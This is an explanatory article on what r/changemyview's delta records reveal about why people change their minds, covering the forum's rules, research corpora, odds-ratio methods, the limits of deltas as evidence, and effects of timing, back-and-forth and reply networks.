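# What Online Records of Conceded Arguments Reveal About Why People Change Their Minds

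## How a Reddit forum records changes of mind

r/changemyview is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ), the symbol mathematicians use for change, and explains what shifted. The forum opened in January 2013 and had about 1.1 million visitors a week in March 2026. Its archive holds thousands of these public concessions, each tied to the reply that prompted it, and since 2016 researchers have used it to study which timing, wording, evidence and tone go with a change of mind. Their findings also bear on debate, a proposed way to oversee AI in which two AI systems argue opposite answers and a less informed judge has to pick the right one without falling for its presentation.

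### The forum and its rules

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician, started the forum at 17, after noticing that his friends all held similar views. He told Malone (2017), in *Change My View On Reddit Helps People Challenge Their Own Opinions*, a broadcast for the American network NPR, that some of its rules grew out of early failures. Some visitors replied to unpopular opinions by calling the poster an idiot, and the discussion turned into a quarrel. Others only agreed, which gave the poster nothing to reconsider. The group responded by banning rudeness and requiring disagreement.

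*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) copies a fuller set of rules, in force by then, from the forum's wiki. Posters must personally hold the view and be open to changing it. They must give their reasons in at least 500 characters, under a title that sums up the view, and be ready to start talking with repliers within three hours of posting. A direct reply must challenge at least one aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Repliers must add something to the conversation, and may not be hostile or accuse anyone of being unwilling to change their mind. Anyone who has acknowledged or hinted at a change of view should award a delta. This last rule makes conceding a duty, but moderators can hardly enforce it against someone who changes their mind and keeps quiet.

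Users who break the rules get a three-day ban, and repeat offenders may be banned permanently, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019). Some rules were added after 2013, so the oldest threads were written under looser ones.

To award a delta, a user replies to the persuasive comment with the symbol and an explanation. *Change My Frame* (2024) describes an automated account, DeltaBot, that monitors the forum for these awards. DeltaBot registers each delta and keeps a public leaderboard. The recipient's total, or status, appears beside their name wherever they comment on the forum. Any reader whose view has changed may give a delta, but the person who wrote the post cannot receive one. A moderator who explained this in a reader comment on Econlib's *change my view* (2015) added that DeltaBot had been broken for a few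 weeks, during which a colleague tracked deltas with a separate program. Most research on the forum covers a period that includes those weeks.

### From post to delta

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reprints, with light edits, an exchange about teachers' pay that shows how the forum's discussions are structured. The original poster, the person who states the view, argued that American schools should pay teachers more in subjects where teachers are scarce. The poster reasoned that the relevant degrees are hard to get, that other employers compete for the people who have them, and that voters would accept a targeted rise more readily than a general one. Two challengers, people who argue against the view, replied directly to the post. Reddit nests each reply under whatever it answers, so a direct reply to the post, called a root reply, starts a separate line of argument. The post and all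 the replies under it make up the thread.

In a root reply, one user warned that unequal pay would breed resentment between departments and teach pupils which subjects the system valued. The original poster gave the user a delta and thanked them for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another user then objected below that English teachers should not resent a colleague whose skills are harder to replace. The forum allows this because only root replies have to oppose the post.

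The other root reply accused the poster of applying free-market thinking to a public good, but this did not persuade the poster, who denied holding any such principle and pointed out that the military pays extra for some scarce skills. A further reply argued that those military jobs carry different responsibilities, whereas all teachers teach, and asked why pay shouldn't rise for all of them. The poster called this a good argument and gave a second delta. The poster still wanted higher pay but now wanted it for more teachers. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) notes that a delta can mark such a modification or a mere concession, as well as a full reversal.

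That second delta appears several replies below the root reply that began the exchange. A researcher could credit the comment that won it, the root reply, or the whole line of argument, and each choice gives a different persuasion rate (the share of attempts that earn a delta).

### The 2016 corpus

In *Winning Arguments*, a Cornell University study, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected the forum's threads from January 2013 to August 2015, leaving out those whose original poster had since deleted their account. They looked for patterns in the 18,363 threads up to 7 May 2015, which contain about 1.1 million posts and replies by some 70,000 people. They set aside the 2,263 threads from the remaining four months to test whether the patterns held there too. They counted only deltas from original posters, who gave 1.5 on average in threads where they gave any.

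Most later studies of the forum reuse this corpus, partly because it is large and anyone can download it. It also records whether an argument worked, which outsiders often cannot tell, as Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) point out in *Changing Views*. A convinced person may stop replying, while someone who has clearly run out of arguments may still hold the belief. When several people argue with the same person, nobody else knows which of them succeeded. On r/changemyview, the persuaded person says who did. Many challengers also try to change the same person's mind about the same question, so researchers can compare their attempts on a fixed audience.

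*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) describes how voters on Debate.org, now closed, marked which side they agreed with before and after a debate and who had argued more convincingly. At the live Intelligence Squared debates studied in *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), the side that gained the larger share of the audience won. These votes record changes of mind among onlookers and credit them to a whole side, whereas a delta comes from the person who held and defended the view and goes to one particular reply.

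Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, used the corpus to study storytelling. After they removed threads that moderators or automated accounts started, 20,436 posts, 1,017,724 comments and 11,643 deltas remained. Freeborn and colleagues used a subset of 3,051 posts. A newer collection, the *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020), runs to September 2017, but researchers still use the older one.

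Because of this reuse, two papers that reach the same result have often studied the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The forum has also grown since those people posted, from about 211,000 subscribers when Tan and colleagues wrote to almost 4 million by 2025.

### How often minds change

How often challengers succeed depends on what counts as an attempt. Tan and colleagues found that about 30% of busy threads, those with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the original poster, ended in a delta. Single replies succeed much less often. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a 2024–25 experiment with AI-written replies, reports a human baseline in which only 2.7% of root replies earned a delta, even counting deltas awarded anywhere in the exchange beneath them. By that measure, both root replies about teachers' pay would count as successes.

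The two rates are roughly compatible, because someone who posts an opinion can have a fair chance of revising it even though nearly every challenger fails. If every root reply independently had the same 2.7% chance of earning a delta, the chance that thirteen would all fail would be 0.973<sup>13</sup>, or about 0.70, which leaves a 30% chance of at least one delta. This calculation is too simple, since some posters yield easily and others not at all, and the two rates come from periods about ten years apart.

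Dividing the deltas in Nabhani and colleagues' version of the corpus by all of its comments gives an even lower rate, about 1.1%, or one delta for every 87 comments. The comment count includes side conversations and other comments that were never attempts to persuade the poster.

### Matched pairs and odds ratios

Researchers compare replies in matched pairs: two replies to the same post, one that won a delta and one that did not. Both were written to the same person, who held the same view for the same reasons. Comparing all winning replies with all losing ones would mislead. If people who post about food changed their minds more readily than people who post about government, and replies about food tended to be shorter, short replies would look persuasive even if their length had no effect.

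Tan and colleagues also tried to match the two replies by content. For each challenger whose line of argument won a delta, they searched the thread for the losing line whose root reply had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together, ignoring very common words. If one reply uses 60 distinct words, the other uses 50, and they share 10, the index is 10/100, or 0.1. Replies with similar vocabulary probably make similar claims, so a difference in their success is more likely to come from how the challengers expressed those claims.

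They also dropped root replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which only ask for clarification. They kept only threads with at least ten challengers and at least three failed lines of argument before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen enough counterarguments. This left 3,456 training pairs and 807 held-out pairs.

In one pair, the original poster argued that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they are not reckless. One challenger gave a numbered list of problems, including who decides what is reckless and how a court would assign fault after a crash. The other described coming up at 65 miles an hour behind a car doing 40, with barely enough time to react. The second reply changed the poster's mind, but it was also longer, and Tan and colleagues did not have enough data to match pairs on length as well as topic.

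Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, built their pairs differently. They took only root replies that had won a delta without further discussion and paired each with a randomly chosen losing root reply from the same thread. This gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Random pairing leaves more differences of substance between the two replies. Under either method, the challengers may still differ in skill, reputation or time of arrival, so finding a feature more often in winning replies does not show that it caused the win.

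Studies often express such differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the invented example below, replies that link to a source succeed more often than replies that don't.

| | Delta | No delta | Persuasion rate per reply | Odds of a delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 replies with a link | 40 | 60 | 40% | 40/60 = 0.67 |
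| 100 replies without a link | 25 | 75 | 25% | 25/75 = 0.33 |

The odds ratio is 0.67/0.33, or 2. The persuasion rate rises from 25% to 40%, so a reply with a link is 1.6 times as likely to persuade, not twice as likely. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, and one below 1 would mean that replies with links did worse.

Real replies differ in many ways at once, so researchers usually estimate odds ratios with logistic regression, which relates the probability *p* of a delta to several features together:

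log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *x* is a feature, such as length or the presence of a link. Its coefficient *b* is the change in the logarithm of the odds when that feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power *b* gives the odds ratio, so a coefficient of 0.69 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.

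How much an odds ratio changes a reply's chance of winning depends on the starting chance. In a set of matched pairs, half the replies have won by construction, so an odds ratio of 2 raises a reply's chance from 50% to 67%. If the starting chance is 3%, which is closer to the forum's real rate, the same odds ratio raises it to just under 6%. Many of the associations in this literature are smaller. Chen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.16 for links, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%, or a 3% chance to about 3.5%.

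### Weighing an argument or taking a shortcut

An odds ratio does not explain why a feature goes with success. Psychologists distinguish two ways a message can persuade. In systematic processing, the reader considers whether the evidence is sound and the conclusion follows. In heuristic processing, the reader relies on a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right, and may accept the conclusion without examining the argument. The terms are associated with the psychologist Shelly Chaiken; Richard Petty and John Cacioppo drew a similar line between "central" and "peripheral" routes to persuasion. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, classes signals of expertise and institutional trust as shortcuts because they affect trust regardless of the argument's content. How much these signals matter depends partly on how involved the reader is.

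Shortcuts can be reasonable, since a challenger with a hundred past deltas may well argue better than a newcomer. But the same high count appears beside that challenger's weak arguments as well as the strong ones.

There are reasons to expect both kinds of processing on r/changemyview. Original posters choose a view they hold, must defend it, and have to explain any delta they give, which should encourage careful reading. But the average post in Nabhani and colleagues' data drew about 50 comments of about 100 words each, or some 5,000 words in total, and the poster has to start answering within three hours. A busy poster could easily rely on a challenger's status or on style cues such as length, formatting or a confident tone. These cues are hard to interpret because they often accompany substance. A longer reply, for example, may contain more reasons. Links raise the same difficulty, since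 a reply that cites sources may win because the poster read them or because citations look like evidence, and the odds ratio would be the same in both cases.

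## What a delta measures

A persuasion rate counts every delta as one success for the challenger, although posters change their minds by very different amounts. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: the poster explicitly abandons the original view (full reversal), revises or qualifies it (modification), or acknowledges good points without fully changing their mind (concession).

### Reversals, modifications and concessions

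Under the rules that Musi and colleagues copied, anyone whose view has changed "in some way" should award a delta, even if the view has not reversed. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a later wording, which forbids any other use of deltas and requires an explanation with each one so that moderators know the change is genuine. Sarcastic deltas, joke deltas and "super-upvote" deltas count as abuse (an upvote is Reddit's ordinary mark of approval). Under this rule, moderators removed one comment that awarded a challenger a delta for at least understanding why the writer felt as they did.

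Read strictly, the rule covers reversals and modifications of a view but not concessions that leave it unchanged. But moderators have little besides the poster's explanation to judge by, and they seldom step in. In three months of moderation data from 2021, Koshy and colleagues found that cases under this rule were fairly uncommon and rarely ended in removal.

Some deltas record only a small change of view. The Next Web describes a poster who compared the treatment of obesity with that of anorexia. A challenger argued that obese people in immediate danger do get treated accordingly, and the poster gave a delta but said this spoke to "a small part" of what they had been thinking. Liz Weeks, a poster whom Malone interviewed, judged gifts by how much good they did the recipient. Challengers attacked that premise for 35 pages without success. Then someone accepted it and argued that cash does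 not always do the most good, because people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. Weeks gave that person a delta but kept her premise. In a thread described in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022), the poster gave one of three deltas to a challenger whose whole reply was that large and small businesses would be hard to define clearly.

No published count of the three types seems to exist. Freeborn and colleagues define them, but their statistical models predict only whether a poster gave any delta. Posters in the 2016 corpus who gave deltas gave 1.5 per thread on average, which suggests that partial changes may be common, since a poster who has abandoned a view has little left of it for a second reply to change. This indirect evidence is weak, because a poster can also credit several replies for one reversal.

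Combining the types of delta can distort a comparison. Suppose 100 gentle replies earn ten deltas, nine for concessions and one for a reversal, while 100 blunt replies earn five, all for reversals. The odds ratio is about 2.1 in favour of the gentle replies, yet the blunt ones reversed five times as many views. This matters for the finding by Freeborn and colleagues that replies which concede a point do better, because a challenger who makes a concession may simply get one in return.

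The same problem affects comparisons between posters. The LessWrong post *How to not earn a delta change my view* suggests that people who state their views at length may award more deltas because they change their minds on a minor point rather than the main one. This is plausible. If challengers had a 5% chance of changing a poster's mind about each separate claim, a post with two claims would yield a delta about 10% of the time and a post with six claims about 26% of the time, even if both posters were equally open-minded.

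Researchers have also used different definitions of a changed view. Chen and colleagues told language models to predict a delta only if the original claim would no longer fully represent what the poster believed, through a total shift or a "substantial adjustment". The delta about obesity might well fail that test, so a model that followed the instruction could be marked wrong. The labelling instructions in *LiFT* (2026), a study of how language models handle conversations over time, are looser and count concessions and acknowledgments as evidence of a changed view.

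### The explanations posters give

The compulsory explanation is the obvious place to look for how much a poster's view changed, and why. Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) collected about 36,000 of these explanations from the forum's first six years for *What Gets Echoed?*, each with the original post and the reply that won the delta. The explanations average 80 words and the winning replies 218, so posters have to leave out most of the argument.

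In one example, the poster held that most artists with hit songs are bad musicians. The winning reply began with the idea that appreciating music is a skill in recognising patterns, which children learn from simple songs. It ended with the point that people also dance to music, study to it and play it at dinner parties, and that pop suits some of these occasions very well. The poster's explanation cites the different purposes of music but doesn't mention pattern recognition. The argument about patterns may have had no effect, or it may have made the poster more receptive to the one they remembered.

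Atkinson and colleagues studied this selection on a large scale by checking which words each explanation reuses from the post or the winning reply. About 60% of the words in an average explanation also occur in the post or the winning reply, while 39% of the words in a winning reply occur in the post it answers. Very common and very rare words are the most likely to be reused. A word found only in the winning reply has a 13.5% chance of being reused, compared with 8.6% for a word found only in the post, as one would expect if posters were responding to what they had just read. Words near the end of either text are reused more often than earlier ones, possibly because challengers put their strongest points last.

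However, posters seem to explain the change in their own terms rather than simply repeat the winning argument. Among content words (not words like "the" and "of"), the grammatical subjects and objects of the poster's sentences are more likely than other words to reappear in the explanation, while those of the challenger's sentences are less likely to.

Atkinson and colleagues then trained models to predict which words posters would echo. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted words that were correct with the share of echoed words that the model found. The best model scored 0.286 on content words, against 0.116 for random guessing. Its most useful clue was whether a word occurred in both the post and the reply. Even so, it could not reliably predict most of the echoed words from the text that posters were answering.

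Even a perfect model of these explanations would not reveal what caused the changes. Atkinson and colleagues say that they study "self-described reasons for persuasion" and not the factors that drive it, and they cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how poorly people can report their own mental processes. A poster can name only the influences they noticed. If a challenger's status or confident tone made an argument seem stronger, the poster would notice only a strong argument and credit its content for the delta. The rules also encourage posters to credit content, because a poster who has to prove that a change is genuine will look for a respectable reason. The absence of style cues from the explanations is therefore poor evidence that they had no effect. The explanations are better evidence of which claim the poster gave up and how much of the view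 survived.

### What posters did in the following year

Another way to test whether a delta marks a real change is to see whether the person behaves differently afterwards. Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, examined which political communities posters took part in before and after they posted on r/changemyview. Reddit consists of topical forums called subreddits, and the ones users choose largely determine what they read on the site. From the 2,000 most popular subreddits of 2019, Petruzzellis and colleagues hand-picked 51 that dealt with political figures, parties, institutions or social issues.

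The researchers used seven years of posts, starting in 2013, and trained a classifier to keep only those on sociopolitical topics. This left about 29,000 users: 13,871 who had given a delta and 15,026 who had not. (The paper lists only 26,074 authors for these posts, so some people may appear in both groups.) For each user, they compared the year before the post with the year after it. They counted a user as having left a subreddit if the user commented there at least once in the first year and never in the second, and as having joined it if the user commented there only in the second year.

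Overall, posters who gave a delta were no more likely to join or leave these communities than posters who did not. The difference appeared in seven of the 51, after a correction for the number of tests:

| Subreddit | What it is |
|---|---|
| The_Donald | Supporters of Donald Trump |
| TrumpCriticizesTrump | Political, about Trump |
| PoliticalHumor | Jokes about US politics |
| LateStageCapitalism | Mockery of modern capitalism |
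| ABoringDystopia | Mockery of modern capitalist society |
| EnlightenedCentrism | Ridicule of political centrists |
| gatekeeping | One of the satirical, meme-based group |

Delta-givers were more likely both to join and to leave most subreddits, so they did not move in any one political direction. The exception was The_Donald, which they were roughly 20% more likely to leave but no more likely to join.

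Petruzzellis and colleagues noticed that most of the seven subreddits rely on satire and memes. They measured "dramatic language" in all 51 subreddits with a list of words typical of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Deltas were more strongly associated with leaving and joining in subreddits that used more of this language, with correlations of 0.46 for leaving and 0.39 for joining, which account for about 21% and 15% of the variation between subreddits. One explanation they offer is that shared jokes mark who belongs to a group, which attracts people moving towards it and puts off people moving away.

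They also trained a neural network to predict which subreddits a delta-giver would join or leave. Its average precision over its top five predictions was 0.20 when given only the text of the post, and 0.23 when given the user's earlier activity in all 51 subreddits. So the topic of a single post predicts later movement almost as well as a year of activity does. But this test included only people who had given deltas. The same link between topic and later interests might exist among posters who kept their views, in which case it would have nothing to do with persuasion.

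Petruzzellis and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes that the change of view caused the change of behaviour. Someone already drifting away from The_Donald might post a wavering opinion about Trump, give a delta readily and then stop commenting there, and the drift would explain both the delta and the departure. The pattern for The_Donald also seems to coincide with Reddit's quarantine and later ban of the subreddit, which would affect the two groups differently if their posts fell at different times. The measure is also crude, since someone who comments once one year and not at all the next counts as having left, and people who read without commenting aren't counted.

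A comparison with another forum suggests that seeking out an argument matters more than conceding one in whether people change communities. Petruzzellis and colleagues matched posters on r/changemyview with similar users of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. The r/changemyview posters had 1.5 times the odds of changing communities, a larger difference than any associated with a delta. The researchers attribute this difference to engagement and open-mindedness.

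The study cannot show whether changed views last, because it tracks where people comment, not what they believe. No one seems to have published a follow-up asking posters months later whether they still held the new view. A delta records a poster's judgment during a discussion in which many strangers are arguing for the other side. Some posters may return to their old opinion after the discussion ends, and others who gave no delta may change their minds weeks later, without the forum's archive showing it.

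### Errors in the record

The forum's posters are not typical of people with opinions, so a persuasion rate measured on them probably overstates how often arguments change minds elsewhere. The forum describes itself as a place for an opinion "you accept may be flawed", so some posters have probably started to doubt before anyone replies, and the delta then goes to whoever completed the change. Freeborn and colleagues add that the users are fluent in English and choose good-faith debate, and that polarising political topics and non-Western issues are underrepresented. The posters are also unusually active on Reddit. Petruzzellis and colleagues found that they had taken part in 107 subreddits on average, against 46 for users of r/AskReddit, and had written more than four times as many comments in political subreddits. Comparisons between two replies to the same poster are less affected by these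 differences, although a kind of argument that works on willing listeners may fail on hostile ones.

Some changes of mind also go unmarked. Freeborn and colleagues call the delta a coarse signal that probably misses partial, private and delayed shifts. A missing delta can therefore mean that the poster rejected the argument, accepted it silently or never read it.

That last possibility affects many replies. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) analysed 3,690,687 comments on sociopolitical posts over nine years. Of these, 38,165 won a delta from the original poster, and another 504,550 received an answer from the poster but no delta. The remaining 3.1 million, about 85%, received neither, and the poster may never have seen many of them. Among comments the poster is known to have read, because they answered or rewarded them, about 7% won a delta, compared with 1% of all comments.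 A feature that only gets a comment noticed could look persuasive in the full set, so the study used the answered comments as an additional control group.

Some of those answered comments would be wrongly counted as failures, because they began exchanges that later succeeded. In the teachers' pay thread, for example, the root reply about free-market thinking would count as a failure even though it led to the second delta. Tan and colleagues avoided a related error. When a root reply led to several exchanges and one of them earned a delta, they kept only that exchange, so that the others would not count as unsuccessful. Even so, a different challenger may have made the poster more receptive beforehand.

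Other cases are missing because of deletions. When a user deletes their account, Reddit replaces the name on the post with "[deleted]", and researchers can no longer reliably tell which replies came from the original poster, so the 2016 corpus leaves out such threads. Atkinson and colleagues dropped every example with a deleted post or comment. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because people might delete a post after a humiliating argument that changed nothing, or after conceding something they would rather not have on record. Koshy and colleagues found that users had deleted less than 1% of the comments collected in 2021 for their study, but that figure covers a few months, not years of deleted accounts.

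Filtering can shape the record further. *Change My Frame* started from 255,287 posts and about 11.5 million comments and ended with 32,306 pairs of a post and a winning reply. It kept only deltas that the original poster gave to a direct reply. This excludes views that changed after some discussion, so a model trained on these pairs learns only from replies that succeeded quickly.

Posters may also make the opposite error and award a delta when their view hasn't changed. They may want to thank someone who took trouble over a reply, or to end a tiring argument gracefully. Forum members admire conceding, and a delta takes little effort to give but counts toward the recipient's place on a public leaderboard. Kal Turnbull, the forum's founder, later launched a separate debate site where, as Engadget (2019) reported, users could mark comments as illuminating as well as award deltas. On Reddit,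 a poster who has learned something but kept their view has only the upvote to show it, and might award a delta instead. How often this happens is unknown, but it would make polite and effortful replies in particular look more persuasive than they are.

### Persuasion and truth

Even a sincere, permanent and correctly credited delta shows only that the poster changed their mind, not whether the new view is closer to the truth. Nobody on the forum checks the new view against a known answer. The poster decides who has won, and a poster who awards a delta was by definition unsure about the question, wrong about it, or right and then talked out of it.

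People can change their minds without getting closer to the truth, as Freeborn and colleagues show with their opening case. In September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford testified to the US Senate that Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had assaulted her, and Kavanaugh denied it. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days after it, only 22% were unsure, while 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh. Both sides gained believers even though their accounts contradicted each other, so at least some of the people who made up their minds must have moved to the wrong answer.

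This can happen without bad reasoning. In the mathematical models that Freeborn and colleagues draw on, people interpret new evidence through their other beliefs, such as how far they trust its source. Two people can therefore each revise their beliefs sensibly in response to the same statement and end up disagreeing more.

What a delta reveals about truth depends on a comparison that the forum's archive does not contain: how often challengers persuade when they are right, and how often when they are wrong. Let *c* be the share of challengers who are right, *r*<sub>1</sub> their persuasion rate and *r*<sub>0</sub> the persuasion rate of those who are wrong. On a factual question with two possible answers, the share of deltas that move a poster to the right one is

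*c* *r*<sub>1</sub> / (*c* *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *c*) *r*<sub>0</sub>).

With invented numbers, and challengers who are right half the time, three quite different forums produce the same overall rate:

| Persuasion rate of challengers who are right | Persuasion rate of challengers who are wrong | Overall persuasion rate | Deltas that move the poster to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 3% | 67% |
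| 3% | 3% | 3% | 50% |
| 2% | 4% | 3% | 33% |

A delta counts in favour of the new view only in the top row. To find out which row describes r/changemyview, someone would have to take posts on factual questions, establish the answers independently and compare the two rates. This wouldn't work for many posts, because questions such as whether pop stars are bad musicians have no answer that can be established independently.

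Odds ratios based on deltas have the same problem, because they don't separate challengers who were right from those who were wrong. If long replies win more deltas, length may help challengers who are right, because they have more good reasons to give, or it may help right and wrong challengers equally. It could also help the wrong ones more, by hiding the weak step in their argument.

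## Timing, exchange and the challengers

A reply's chance of winning a delta depends partly on circumstances outside its text, such as when it arrives, whether the poster answers it and who wrote it. A good argument can fail because it comes too late for the poster to read. Tan and colleagues studied these circumstances in threads with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, which excludes views that few people contested and posts that the poster abandoned.

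### Early and late arrivals

Early challengers do better than later ones, even though those who wait can read other people's attempts and see how the poster responds to them. In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Experienced challengers might watch the forum closely and reply first, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with only first-time participants and found that earlier entry still helped.

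Because of the three-hour rule, posters are probably online for the first replies, but they may have left before the tenth challenger appears. Reddit's display order depends partly on upvotes, and early replies have longer to collect them. The first challengers can also make the obvious objections, so later ones have to repeat those or think of something new. Some late challengers are arguing with a poster who has already conceded. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2024) reports an average of 64 replies before the first delta and 29 after it in a sample of 3,051 threads from the same corpus.

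Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020), in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, found an even stronger association with timing. They trained a model to identify the delta-winning comments in whole discussions, which averaged about 90 comments. With all features on a common scale, a comment's position in the discussion had the largest weight, −0.674, meaning that later comments were less likely to win. The next largest was 0.117, for links. They scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen winning comment above a randomly chosen losing one, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that used only context, such as position, discussion length and the writer's status, scored 0.84, compared with 0.73 for one that used only wording.

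These figures probably overstate the benefit of arriving early. Guo and colleagues kept only discussions in which the poster gave a delta, so every comment written after the last delta counts as a late failure, however good it was. Their context features also included whether the poster wrote the comment, which helps a model predict deltas simply because posters cannot award them to themselves.

Early challengers had a smaller advantage in the matched pairs of Tan and colleagues, where order of entry alone identified the winner in 54.3% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Because of how the pairs were selected, the poster was still replying after several failed attempts at persuasion. The smaller advantage suggests that early challengers benefit largely from reaching posters who are still reading.

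### Back-and-forth

Tan and colleagues looked at exchanges between only the poster and the challenger who wrote the root reply, and counted the challenger's replies. Some back-and-forth was associated with a higher chance of a delta, but only up to a point. When the challenger made five replies, the success rate was about 1 in 3,000. None of the 129 exchanges with six or more succeeded.

The initial rise may largely reflect whether the poster is paying attention. Many single replies probably go unread, whereas a challenger who writes a second reply has usually received an answer to the first. A second reply also lets the challenger address the poster's actual objection, as the follow-up about military jobs did in the thread on teachers' pay.

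Tan and colleagues suggest that very long exchanges may be a sign of "futile insistence". That could mean the extra replies do harm, perhaps by making the poster defensive, or only that they are wasted on posters who were never going to yield. Persuadable posters may also concede early, which ends their exchanges, so that the long exchanges are mostly with resistant posters.

Sorting alone can make the share of exchanges that end in a delta fall steeply as the number of replies grows. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 exchanges, 100 are with posters who have an even chance of conceding after each reply and 900 are with posters who will never concede. A delta ends the exchange, and after each unsuccessful reply half of the remaining challengers give up. About 10% of the exchanges that end after one reply end in a delta, compared with about 5% of those that end after two, 3% after three and 0.7%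 after five. The share falls because hardly any persuadable posters remain in the longer exchanges, even though those who do are as likely to concede to a fifth reply as to a first.

So the decline does not show that persistence puts people off. Testing that would require randomly assigning challengers either to stop after two replies or to continue, and no one seems to have done this.

The figures for the longest exchanges also need caution. Even if the true success rate were 1%, there would be about a 27% chance of seeing no successes in 129 attempts. The rate at five replies is much too low to be bad luck, but it may be partly a technical artifact. If "1 in 3,000" describes about 3,000 actual exchanges, the number of exchanges falls abruptly to 129 at six or more replies, although many challengers would probably carry on. In an alternating exchange, the challenger's fifth reply is nine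 levels deep, and Reddit normally displays about ten levels before hiding the rest behind a link. A download that missed some of those links would cut long exchanges short and lose any deltas further down.

### More challengers

The more people challenge a view, the more likely the poster is to change it, but each additional challenger adds less. Some slowing is inevitable, because a thread needs only one delta to count as a success. If every challenger independently had a 3% chance of earning a delta, ten challengers would give a thread a 26% chance of success, twenty would give it 46% and forty would give it 70%. In practice the chance levels off sooner, because challengers repeat one another, posters read fewer of the later replies, and some posters will not yield to anyone.

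A larger crowd might help because it brings a wider range of arguments, one of which suits the poster. Or the number of people who disagree might sway the poster, an effect psychologists call social proof. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues compared single lines of argument, where people mostly discuss the same point, that had the same number of replies, from two to four. Lines with one challenger consistently won deltas more often than lines with several.

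This counts against the idea that adding challengers is enough to persuade a poster, but the lines being compared may differ in other ways. Tan and colleagues note that challengers in the same line may contradict one another, and that root replies which attract several people may already be weaker. The poster's involvement probably differs too. In a three-reply line with one challenger, the middle reply normally comes from the poster, whereas a line with several challengers may be an argument among themselves, like the one about whether English teachers would resent better-paid colleagues. The comparison also doesn't rule out social proof across the whole thread, since a poster who faces ten separate objections may feel outnumbered even if no two are alike.

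Several challengers may also change a view together, although only one gets the delta. Guo and colleagues describe a poster they call Alice, who argued that random encounters (surprise battles that interrupt play in games such as *Final Fantasy*) are a bad game mechanic. Bob replied that they had survived because people liked them, but Alice answered only his other point, about the limits of old hardware. Chris argued that random rewards make things more addictive. Alice objected that this doesn't make them good, and Dave replied that what is good or fun in a game is subjective. Then Ella made a point close to Bob's unanswered one, that people who like gambling enjoy this sort of mechanic, and Alice found she had become sentimental about random encounters and did not quite want them to go away.

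If influence accumulates in this way, a model that processes the comments in order should predict deltas better than one that scores each comment separately. With the same features, the sequential model did only slightly better, raising the AUC from 0.86 to 0.87, and to 0.90 when Guo and colleagues divided each discussion at the poster's replies. A more elaborate model, which linked related comments that were further apart, as Bob's and Ella's were, scored only 0.70. Guo and colleagues suspect that their hand-written rules for linking comments were at fault. So far, examples like Alice's support accumulation more strongly than the models' results do.

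Guo and colleagues have better evidence that a comment's success depends on who is reading it. They asked 29 US military reservists, as outside readers, to rate how persuasive comments from 72 discussions were on a scale from 1 to 5. The reservists rated comments that had changed the poster's mind, and so won a delta, only slightly higher on average than the others (3.42 against 3.18).

### Position in the reply network

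Dambanemuya and colleagues asked whether a challenger's place in the discussion predicts success. They treated each thread as a network in which every reply links its writer to the person being answered. Like Tan and colleagues, they paired winners with non-winners who used similar vocabulary, then measured both challengers' positions in the network immediately before the award. The last column of the table shows the difference between the winners' and non-winners' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary.

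| Measure | What it captures | Delta winners | Matched non-winners | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree | Replies received | 1.37 | 1.52 | −0.05 |
| Out-degree | Replies written | 2.14 | 2.02 | 0.05 |
| Degree ratio | Replies written divided by replies received | 1.66 | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| Betweenness | How often the person lies on the shortest chain of replies between two others | 27.3 | 21.0 | 0.03 |
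| Authority score | Replies received from prominent participants | 0.036 | 0.039 | −0.02 |
| Hub score | Replies written to prominent participants | 0.523 | 0.492 | 0.10 |

Most of these differences are tiny. The largest is in the degree ratio, the number of replies a person had written relative to the number they had received, which was higher for winners before their success. A model that used only this ratio reached an AUC of 0.614, compared with 0.648 for one that used the text of the replies and 0.701 for one that used both, so the ratio contains some information that the text does not.

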